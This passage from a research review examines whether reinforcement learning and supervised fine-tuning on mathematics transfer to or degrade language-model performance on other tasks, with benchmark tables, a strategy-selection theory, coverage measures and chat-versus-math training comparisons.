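| 900 | +4.91 | −1.11 | 6.02 |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 | 6.19 |

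They conclude that the model increasingly overfits to mathematics. The trend is fairly smooth, but FinBench again accounts for much of it. The FinBench score fell from 50.0 percent after half a pass to 49.1 percent after one pass, 47.7 after one and a half, and 46.9 after two. No other out-of-domain benchmark declined steadily over those four tests.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. After one pass, the longer run shows an out-of-domain change of −0.92, while the main experiment shows −1.81 after about the same amount of training. The difference between the two runs is nearly as large as the whole decline within the longer one. The testing may also have changed. After one pass in the longer run, the MATH500 score was 11.6 points below the untrained model's while GSM8K was 8.5 points above it, and it would be odd for mathematics training to do both.

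Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model gained 6.47 points in-domain and 1.41 out-of-domain, and both changes were again significant. They emphasize that the gap between the two numbers is about 5 points for either starting model, and they take this as confirmation that the gains don't generalize. But Llama improved outside mathematics while the other model got worse, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the training does harm.

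However, the Llama model's improvement may not be real transfer. Its score on MedQA, a medical exam, rose from 20.1 to 53.5 percent, and mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine. The first score is about what guessing would give, so the training probably taught it to state its answers in a readable form.

### The same problems on Qwen and Gemma

Huan and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning for one and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the other two.

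The reinforcement-learning model improved on all eight non-mathematical benchmarks. Besides the gains in conversation and common sense described earlier, its score rose from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on GPQA and from 29.7 to 40.6 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The SFT model trained on long "thinking" solutions did nearly as well on GPQA, at 55.9 percent, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 21.9. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, its score fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and that of the other SFT model, trained on shorter solutions, fell to 41.4.

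This experiment compares the two methods much more fairly than an audit does, though their learning rates differed. The SFT runs used a rate 50 times higher than the reinforcement-learning run, so each update could move the model further from where it started. Both rates are ordinary for their methods, but the experiment doesn't show how much forgetting SFT would cause at a lower learning rate.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on nearly the same problems with the same algorithm, so their results should be close to those from 2025. The table compares the two reinforcement-learning runs.

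| Benchmark | 2025 run | 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| GPQA | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 |
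| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

On ACPBench, the two trained models scored within a point of each other, but the gain was 55 points in one experiment and 12 in the other. Both experiments started from the same untrained model, so the difference in gains must come from how the models were tested. Most of the apparent transfer to planning in the 2025 experiment was probably the model learning to give answers that the grader could parse.

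The IFEval and HaluEval results are harder to explain. The two experiments started from nearly the same scores on both benchmarks, but the scores rose in the first and fell by 6 to 7 points in the second. The 2026 run was longer, at 200 steps instead of 140, but it also improved much less on AIME 2024. Something in the training or testing clearly differed, and the published settings don't make it obvious what. Neither run alone supports a strong conclusion about whether mathematics training harms a model's ability to follow instructions.

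Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. Qwen gained 11.8 points on planning while Gemma lost 4.3, and Gemma gained 9.3 points on using software tools while Qwen lost 8.2. Some of these opposing changes were small, such as +0.9 and −0.5 on HEAD-QA.

However, Gemma gained only about 2 points on average across the four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 12 for Qwen. It had little new mathematical skill to transfer, so its out-of-domain losses are weak evidence that such skill fails to carry over.

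Both models got worse at following instructions, at spotting fabrications, and on two tests of refusing harmful requests. Qwen lost between 6 and 9 points on each of these, and Gemma lost between 1 and 2. These shared losses are better evidence of forgetting than the mixed results elsewhere, and this kind of forgetting is more worrying for a company that wants to release the model.

SFT lowered scores far more. Qwen's IFEval score fell from 66.2 to 22.0, and Gemma's from 69.3 to 23.9. Both models scored zero on HaluEval and on a set of science questions. A model that knew no science would still guess some answers correctly, so a score of zero almost certainly means that the grader found no usable answers. The science test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, which a long reasoning trace can easily use up before it reaches an answer.

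Two of the benchmarks, HEAD-QA and MC-TACO, avoid this problem because they are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. After SFT, Qwen's HEAD-QA score was unchanged at about 36 percent and its MC-TACO score had risen from 50.0 to 66.7. Gemma's scores fell by 5 and 9 points. Much of Qwen's apparent forgetting may therefore be difficulty in giving a short, readable answer. Gemma seems to have lost some ability too, though much less than its scores of zero suggest. Cheng and colleagues point out that the solutions came from another Qwen model, so they were probably a better match for Qwen than for Gemma.

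### Does the starting model explain the clash?

One popular explanation is that a purely pretrained model has a lot of ability that its first answers don't show. Reinforcement learning on almost any subject brings this out and teaches the model how to present an answer. A model that developers have already tuned has less to gain because it has already gone through this process.

This fits the broad pattern. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and Huan and colleagues, the large out-of-domain gains came from pretrained models, while the distilled model and Gemma changed little. But these models also differ in size, maker and pretraining data. Li and colleagues ran a better test by giving the same training to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one only pretrained and one also tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

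| Training | Test | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | MATH500 | +12.0 | +4.2 |
| | CountDown (arithmetic puzzles) | +18.3 | +9.6 |
| | HumanEval (programming) | −9.8 | −8.5 |
| | MBPP (programming) | −13.0 | 0.0 |
| | Zebra puzzles | +30.4 | −13.6 |
| Mathematics | HumanEval | +11.9 | −4.9 |
| | MBPP | −25.6 | −9.2 |
| | Knights and knaves | +8.9 | +14.9 |
| | Zebra puzzles | +21.2 | −1.8 |
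| Code | MATH500 | −5.6 | +3.0 |
| | Knights and knaves | −4.0 | +7.4 |
| | Zebra puzzles | +31.0 | +0.6 |

The Zebra results support the explanation well. The pretrained model started near zero and gained more than 20 points from every kind of training, while the tuned model started at 31.5 percent and barely improved. Logic training also helped the pretrained model more than the tuned model on MATH500.

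The code results contradict it. Training on code made the pretrained model worse at mathematics and knights-and-knaves puzzles, but the tuned model better at both. Li and colleagues found in the pretrained model's responses that it had picked up rigid habits from the code problems, which led to inconsistent formats that the grader couldn't parse. Training can evidently worsen a model's answer format as well as improve it.

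The pretrained model's score changed more than the tuned model's in ten of the twelve rows, but it improved in only seven, compared with six for the tuned model. Starting from a pretrained model seems to make both the gains and the losses from training larger.

Some of the losses also depend on the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The pretrained model trained on knights and knaves puzzles scored 51.8 percent on MBPP with the template used in training, which is the 13-point loss shown in the table. With the template that Qwen models normally use, it scored 64.4 percent, almost exactly what the model scored before training on the puzzles, so it could still program.

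Cheng and colleagues tested the claim that pretrained models have more hidden ability. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and counted the problems that a model solved at least once. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, in percent.

| Model | Average single attempt | Solved at least once in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 15.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen, after training | 33.5 | 83.3 |
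| Gemma, before training | 24.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma, after training | 27.8 | 76.7 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve nearly every problem at least occasionally. Training doubled its success rate on a single attempt but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve at all. The fall from 90.0 to 83.3 is a difference of only two problems. This result is consistent with reinforcement learning mostly making a model's existing solutions more likely. An exception is BoxNet, a generated task that Qwen rarely solved at first, where training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34 to 51 percent.

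Gemma also had plenty of hidden ability. It could solve 80 percent of the problems given enough attempts, but training raised its single-attempt score by only about 3 points. A lack of hidden ability in tuned models therefore doesn't fully explain the small gain, and nobody has shown why training didn't bring out more of Gemma's ability.

Differences between models other than tuning also matter. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of the same size on mathematics, both tuned to follow instructions, and one gained about nine times as much on MATH as the other. A tuned model also made broad gains elsewhere in that experiment, which is further evidence against the idea that only raw models have much to gain.

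The starting model therefore only partly explains these results. It explains why a pretrained model can gain 20 points on a test that has little to do with its training, and it is a good reason to discount such gains. But it doesn't predict which skills will improve or suffer, or explain why two experiments with the same starting model produced conflicting results on following instructions.

### Training on knowledge-intensive questions

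Hu and colleagues trained the third copy of their distilled model on 40,000 questions from many subjects, after removing mathematics, code and simple recall of facts. The model improved at mathematics but got worse on the domain it was trained on. They suggest that unstructured reasoning is broader than structured reasoning and includes most of what mathematics requires.

The model's scores rose on all four mathematics benchmarks, three of them by a point or less, and the weighted average gain was only about 1.4 points. Its losses were mostly on FinBench, where its score fell by 10.6 points, and MedQA, where it fell by 4.0. The model gained 2 points on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, and its scores changed little on the legal and table benchmarks.

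The model did improve on the training questions, where its average reward rose by 71 percent. The problem is probably that "knowledge-intensive" tasks aren't one domain, so getting better at short exam questions from many subjects doesn't necessarily help with finance problems or legal questions. Missing knowledge is a second obstacle. The untrained model scored 26 percent on MedQA, roughly what guessing would give, and rewarding correct answers is a poor way to teach a model medical facts it doesn't have. Mathematics depends less on facts, so a general improvement in careful reasoning would be easier to see there.

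Hu and colleagues' measurements support the view that knowledge-intensive tasks vary more. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks, then used GPT-4o to label each reasoning step by type, such as planning, setting up, calculating or checking. They compared the mix of steps between benchmarks using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. The average divergence between two benchmarks was 0.19 within the knowledge-intensive group, 0.15 within mathematics and 0.14 within code.

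Those differences are in the right direction but too small to explain much. The divergence between code and the knowledge-intensive group was 0.69, so by this measure the knowledge-intensive benchmarks resemble each other far more than they resemble code. Yet the third copy had a significant loss on its own domain and almost no change on programming, the opposite of what we would expect if similar steps made skills transfer. The experiment used one very small model and one training run, so it doesn't establish that training on unstructured questions is a good route to mathematics.

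### Limits within mathematics

Skills don't always transfer between one kind of mathematics and another. CountDown, one of the tests used by Li and colleagues, asks for a calculation that reaches a target using each given number exactly once. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 make 24 when multiplied together. Training the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 varied mathematics problems raised its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 56.4 to 76.0 percent, but its CountDown score fell from 1.05 to 0.04 percent. Li and colleagues examined the model's answers from before this training and found that it struggled to use every number exactly once.

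Training on CountDown itself raised the CountDown score to 76.6 percent and the MATH500 score to 67.2 percent. The instruction-tuned model's result was less surprising, with its CountDown score rising from 24.4 to 35.3 percent after training on the varied problems. Apparently, a model that already follows instructions can better apply its mathematical skills when a problem has an unusual rule.

OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark from 2025, tests this kind of limit directly. It has separate sets of problems for extending a known method to harder cases, combining methods, and finding a new approach, but Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the three. Reinforcement learning raised that average from 11.4 to 17.7 percent for Qwen3-14B-Base and left Gemma-3-12B-IT at about 14 percent. By comparison, the same Qwen model reached 87.4 percent on MATH500. Although SFT appeared to do harm elsewhere,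 it did slightly better than reinforcement learning on OMEGA, at 21.3 percent.

Rewording the text around a problem can affect a model's score much more than changing the problem itself. Li and colleagues tested their instruction-tuned model, which they had trained on knights and knaves puzzles, on MATH500 with three prompt templates. It scored 73.2 percent with the template from its training, 3.2 percent with a blank template and 1.8 percent with the standard Qwen template, which asks only for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The model is brittle to changes in the template, although some of the drop may come from how the grader looks for answers. The researchers don't report how the untrained model scores with each template, so the training may not have caused the drop.

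Larger models also do worse on harder versions of the same tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from January 2025, on easy and hard settings of their generated problems. On geometry, o3-mini scored 33 points lower on the hard setting, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points lower. The researchers take the drops as a sign that the models apply memorized templates, but harder problems also require more steps, and people would score lower on them too.

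These results are old for such a fast-moving field. The Qwen and Gemma models in the training experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 25 percent on AIME 2025 in one experiment and 38 percent in the other. Hu and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scored 100 percent on the same exam. The low scores on harder mathematics are therefore weak evidence of what larger models can learn, and nobody has published the same before-and-after comparisons for them.

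## Why training on one domain helps some tasks and harms others

In the 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics made Qwen3-14B-Base better at planning but worse at following instructions. They propose that mixed results like this occur because RL mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. A strategy that becomes more common can help with one task but displace the right approach to another. They prove this for a simplified model, but the evidence that real models work the same way is incomplete.

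### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues reduce a reasoning trace to two steps. The model first picks a strategy from a fixed library, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case. It then carries out that strategy and gives an answer. A strategy is valid for a problem if it can lead to a correct answer, so

chance of success = sum over valid strategies of (chance of picking it × chance of carrying it out correctly)

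RL rewards only valid strategies, so it makes them more likely on the training problems and invalid ones less likely. A small penalty for drifting from the base model preserves the proportions among the valid strategies. If the base model picked one twice as often as another, the trained model does too.

These changes spread to new problems. The model represents each problem as a list of numbers, called features, and two problems overlap if their features point in similar directions. Suppose training doubles the probability of a strategy on one training problem. On a new problem with an overlap of 1, the strategy's weight also doubles. With an overlap of 0.5, it grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), and with an overlap of 0, it stays the same. The effects of all training problems multiply, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

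RL therefore doesn't harm performance on problems that have no overlap with the training data, because it doesn't change how the model approaches them. It can harm performance on problems that resemble the training data but need a different strategy. For example, a word problem with a missing distance looks much like the complete problems in a mathematics dataset.

### The result for a new problem

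A strategy gets support on a new problem from every overlapping training problem for which it is valid. In the limit of long training and a penalty that shrinks toward zero, only the strategies with the most support survive. If we call these the favored strategies, then

chance of picking a valid strategy after RL = base probability of strategies that are both favored and valid ÷ base probability of all favored strategies

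In symbols, with F for the favored strategies, V for the valid ones and P₀ for the base model's probabilities:

P_RL(V) = P₀(F ∩ V) ÷ P₀(F)

The trained model uses only the strategies that training favors, and it chooses among them as the base model would. In the invented example below, training favors calculation and enumeration equally.

| Strategy | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate directly | 0.50 | 0.625 |
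| Enumerate cases | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Ask which reading is meant | 0.20 | 0 |

If only enumeration is valid for the new problem, the chance of picking a valid strategy rises from 0.30 to 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, because training has removed asking as an alternative. If the problem is ambiguous and only asking is valid, the chance falls from 0.20 to zero.

When every training problem has a single answer, as in most RLVR datasets, training doesn't reinforce asking clarifying questions. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test their theory on clarifying questions, so this example is only an illustration.

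The example also depends on an exact tie between calculation and enumeration. If enumeration were invalid for one of a thousand overlapping training problems, it would have slightly less support than calculation and would also disappear in the limit. Real training stops well before that limit, so small differences in support should have smaller effects.

### Imitating a teacher

RL reinforces every strategy that works on the training problems, but SFT reinforces only those in the demonstrations. If the teacher in this example always calculates directly, the student learns to do the same. Its use of enumeration then falls from 0.30 to zero, even though enumeration would also have solved the training problems. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is why SFT is more prone to forgetting.

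SFT can also outperform RL. If the teacher always enumerates and the new problem needs enumeration, SFT raises the model's chance of choosing enumeration from 0.30 to 1, while RL raises it only to 0.375. By the same logic, demonstrations of clarifying questions could teach a model to ask them, while RL on answerable problems could not.

### What the assumptions leave out

The proof assumes that the training problems' features are orthogonal, meaning that no two problems overlap. This assumption fits a mathematics dataset poorly, because many of the problems are similar. Cheng and colleagues note that the analysis also works if the features are linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others. That still requires at least as many features as training problems, or about 48,000 for their dataset.

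They also assume linear softmax policies, in which the model scores each strategy with a weighted sum of the problem's features and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes the weights but not the features. In a real network, training can change the features too, so the model might learn to distinguish ambiguous problems from complete ones.

The formula also assumes that the penalty is vanishingly small but not zero. With no penalty, only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start survive. In the example, enumeration would then disappear if calculation was also more likely on the training problems. Huan and colleagues used no penalty in their RL run, so the formula doesn't directly describe it.

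Predicting scores also requires assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out strategies on the new task. This leaves out improvements such as more accurate arithmetic.

The fixed library rules out new strategies. Qu (2026) examined this limit in *Primitives and Paths* by training three small models on artificial tasks that combine simpler skills. Some models could perform every skill reliably but didn't improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills, they sometimes succeeded, and RL then brought large gains. A model can apparently build new solutions from skills it already has, but it must sometimes succeed before RL can help.

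The limiting formula also leaves out the order of training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* saved successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. It measured how far each problem's success rate had fallen from its best level during training. The average fall was larger with the original order in all six comparisons. For a Llama model trained on programming, it was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with shuffling. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced the fall in all six cases.

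### Fewer strategies per question

To see whether RL changes strategies in practice, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base with its mathematics-trained version on 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model answered every question 16 times. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the strategy in each response and then grouped the descriptions. Its input did not include which model had written each response or whether the response was correct. A second OpenAI model checked the results.

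The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. The base model used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list) in eight responses, compared pairs one by one in six, and sorted positions by value in two. The trained model used binary search in all 16 of its responses.

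This fits the theory, but the counts include strategies that don't work, so a lower count could mean that the model has dropped bad methods, lost useful alternatives, or both.

The trained model used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question in 12.7 percent of its responses. This doesn't show that RL created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second set of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first and would be a useful comparison, but Cheng and colleagues don't report one.

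They also give examples of failures outside these benchmarks. When asked to use a software tool to look up five facts about axolotls, the base model correctly made one request. The trained model made the same request but failed because it went on to invent further exchanges with the tool and repeat the request. This could be a change of strategy, but such a change is harder to see in another example, where the trained model wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a statement about two magazines contained a mistake.

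The researchers don't measure feature overlaps or list the valid strategies for any benchmark. The theory can therefore explain a rise or fall in scores after it happens, but the researchers haven't used it to predict which scores would fall.

### Coverage over many attempts

A model might use a strategy less often without losing it completely. Researchers look for this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. For a problem with a chance p of success on each attempt,

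chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts is about 64 percent when p is 0.001 and almost 100 percent when p is 0.01. Pass@1024 therefore depends mostly on problems that the model hardly ever solves. It is also a poor measure for multiple-choice tests, since random guessing among four options has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in just 16 attempts.

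*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that RL-trained models solve more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RL can raise or lower coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, without creating new strategies. Coverage falls if RL removes the valid strategies for enough problems, and rises if RL makes very rare valid strategies more common.

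After mathematics training, Qwen no longer solved two AIME 2024 problems that the base model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The trained model also solved two AIME 2025 problems that the base model never had, one 24 times and the other once. These measurements can be fragile, since three of the four changes depend on three or fewer correct responses.

A programming problem gives much stronger evidence of a lost ability. The task is to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first, which makes the calculation fast. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 times because every program was too slow. On another problem, its successes rose from 0 to 74. Across 377 programming problems, the model stopped solving 22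 and started solving 12 others, even though its average success rate on a single attempt rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute falling coverage instead to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its estimated success rate already implies a Pass@256 (the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts) of almost 100 percent. More training on that problem can barely improve coverage but can still narrow the range of solutions the model uses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset. Between the fifth and last passes, its average single-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

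Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Total coverage can therefore fall even when a model gains new abilities. An increase can also be misleading, because a prompt template that suppresses reasoning makes the base model's coverage look low. When *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compared models using the same reasoning template, Pass@256 on harder mathematics problems changed by no more than 0.4 points.

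### Shifts inside the model

Huan and colleagues looked for signs of forgetting inside their models. They gave each trained model and its base model the same questions and recorded the activity in every layer. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these recordings to two main directions of variation, and measured the distance between the two models' average positions. The table compares these distances with the changes in scores for three models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base.

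| | RL | SFT, long thinking | SFT, no long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on mathematics | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Shift on other reasoning | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Shift on non-reasoning tasks | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |
| Average score change on non-reasoning tasks, points | +7.6 | −24.5 | −16.6 |

They also compared the models' token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. On IFEval, the test of following instructions, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model without long thinking. On MATH500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

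A third measure shows which words changed. The researchers checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. The average difference in rank was 0.98 for the RL model and 10.6 for the SFT model without long thinking. When asked to write a resignation email, the RL model produced 14 tokens whose rank had changed, while an SFT model produced 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". Part of that difference may be due to length, since a longer response has more tokens that can change.

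In the comparison between RL and SFT, smaller shifts went with less forgetting, but this is only a correlation. The methods also used different training text and learning rates, and either difference could have caused both the shifts and the forgetting. Some results also don't fit well with the idea that larger shifts cause more forgetting. On non-reasoning tasks, the RL model and the SFT model with long thinking shifted by nearly the same amount, yet the RL model improved and the SFT model got much worse. The other SFT model shifted three times as far but lost fewer points than the one with long thinking. Among the audited models, LIMO-32B and S1.1-32B started from the same base model and both shifted by 7.5 on these tasks, but LIMO lost about 3 points on average, while S1.1 lost at least 17.

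Training can harm a model on other tasks even when it changes the model as little as possible. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, RL finds the solution closest to the base model among all those that always succeed on the training task. In the invented example, this means the model stops asking and keeps using the other two strategies in the same proportion to each other. It then always chooses a valid strategy on the training problems, but it can no longer handle a problem that requires asking.

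Shenfeld and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the size of the shift matters in itself. They trained a small network to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd, then measured how much it had forgotten about classifying pictures of clothing. The size of the shift, measured by KL divergence on the digit task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the network's internal activity accounted for only about half. In their language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent.

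They then worked out which correct labels would change the small network's output least and used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with RL. Because they deliberately reduced the shift, this is stronger evidence that the shift causes forgetting than the comparisons between language models. But they did this only with the small network, and they don't know why larger shifts cause more forgetting.

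Later results suggest that the relationship doesn't always hold. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger shifts often accompanied less forgetting after training on a biomedical dataset, though there were only six results for each combination of model and task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that staying close to the old model on new training data prevents forgetting only if the old and new data are similar. A model could therefore change little on mathematics problems but a lot on legal contracts.

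## Experiments with open-ended and mixed training

Nearly all of the training described so far used questions with checkable answers, so it can't show how much a model would gain from practice on open-ended requests. Yin and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and others on chat, then compared them. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, while mathematics training improved conversation much less than chat training did.

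### Separating the prompts from the reward

Most comparisons of this kind change both the type of prompt and the source of reward, because researchers usually score mathematics with a verifier and chat with a reward model. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. Most runs used 5,000 prompts from one of three sources: competition mathematics, "web" questions, and chat requests such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The web questions came mostly from science and engineering, with some from business, economics and history, and all had reference answers. A verifier or a reward model could score the mathematics and web answers, but only the reward model could score chat.

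Every run used the PPO algorithm. It resembles GRPO, but a second network predicts the reward for each response, and training makes responses that score higher than predicted more likely.

The researchers measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500. For each instruction, a judge model compares the trained model's response with one from a version of GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins. AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for length, since judges tend to prefer longer responses.

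| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
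| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The chat model solved only three fewer MATH500 problems than the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, although just 4.4 percent of the chat model's training prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training kept a small advantage on the AIME. It raised the average score over three years of exams from 7.7 to 14.3 percent, while chat training raised it to 11.7 percent.

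Conversational performance depended much more on the training. Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45 percent of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71 percent of its gain on Arena-Hard. This is a fairly large amount of transfer, but a model trained only on mathematics still ends up well behind one trained on chat.

Changing the reward while keeping the mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. The same change on web prompts added 12.7 points, probably because answers to those questions can differ in more than whether the final result is right. Changing the prompts from mathematics to chat under the same reward model had a larger effect, raising the score from 34.3 to 61.2. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier, scored only 30.3 despite using 46 times as many web prompts.

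The mathematics model gained about 26 points on AlpacaEval without a reward model, so Yin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require one.

Results depend on the training method as well as the prompts. SFT on 5,000 chat conversations lowered the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2 and the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 2.6.

### A low starting point for conversation

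Part of the gain in conversation probably comes from learning to finish a response, which can raise scores on other tests too. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 percent of the untrained model's responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2 percent after mathematics training with a verifier.

Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which can already hold a conversation. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9, so the model had plenty of room to improve. Its MATH500 score rose by about 3 points with either kind of training, so it had little new mathematical skill to transfer. Even so, the small chat gains from mathematics make the large gain on Qwen look more like learning to give a proper answer than like mathematical reasoning carrying over into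 conversation.

The ranking was the same for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. It scored 14.2 on AlpacaEval before training, 35.6 after training on mathematics with a verifier and 63.6 after training on chat.

### Whether the judges prefer quality or style

In the chat runs, one language model supplied the reward and another judged the result. If both are biased toward the same style, a trained model can win by adopting that style without becoming more helpful.

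Response length seems to explain little of the chat model's advantage. The chat model's median AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the models trained with a verifier, but AlpacaEval already adjusts for length. Arena-Hard also offers a score that removes the estimated effects of length and text formatting. With that adjustment, the chat model's score fell from 79.4 to 77.0 and the mathematics model's from 64.2 to 62.8, so the gap narrowed only from 15.2 to 14.2 points.

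The choice of judge made a bigger difference. The main results used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses, the chat model still won, but its lead over the mathematics model shrank from 31 to 13 points on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard.

Runs with two smaller reward models scored about 54 on AlpacaEval, still far above the runs with a verifier. But their developers trained these models on the same preference data as the main reward model, so all three may reward the same qualities in a response. None of the controls covers flattery or a confident tone, and no people rated the responses.

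Open-ended chat is also different from ambiguity. About 4 percent of the chat prompts came from FalseQA, a collection of questions with false premises. In another prompt, a teacher wants help with a science project and offers to give more information, so a good response would ask for it. But Yin and colleagues didn't test whether training changed how often the models ask questions, challenge a premise or point out a second reading, and a judge could easily prefer a polished guess to any of these.

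### Combining mathematics with chat

A developer can combine the two kinds of training. In a run with half mathematics and half chat, the model kept the full gain on MATH500 and most of the gain in conversation.

Using a verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. The MATH500 gain could be chance, because two runs of the original mixture with different random seeds scored 80.6 and 78.6. The AlpacaEval loss is less likely to be chance, because those two runs differed by only 1.5 points. The verifier itself may not have caused the loss, because the researchers also divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the run with two kinds of reward, to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and this changed how much chat counted in training.

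They also tried the two kinds of training one after the other. Mathematics followed by chat gave the best MATH500 score of any run, 83.2, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. When chat came first, the later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, which looks like forgetting, but raised the Arena-Hard score slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. Each of these models had twice as much training as those in the table, so the results don't show that training in stages is better than mixing.

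### The order of subjects

Training order can matter far more when every subject has checkable answers. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science and knights-and-knaves puzzles in all six orders, and also on all three together. The table shows the final scores in percent. The last row gives the scores of three separate models, each trained and tested on one subject.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
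|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 |
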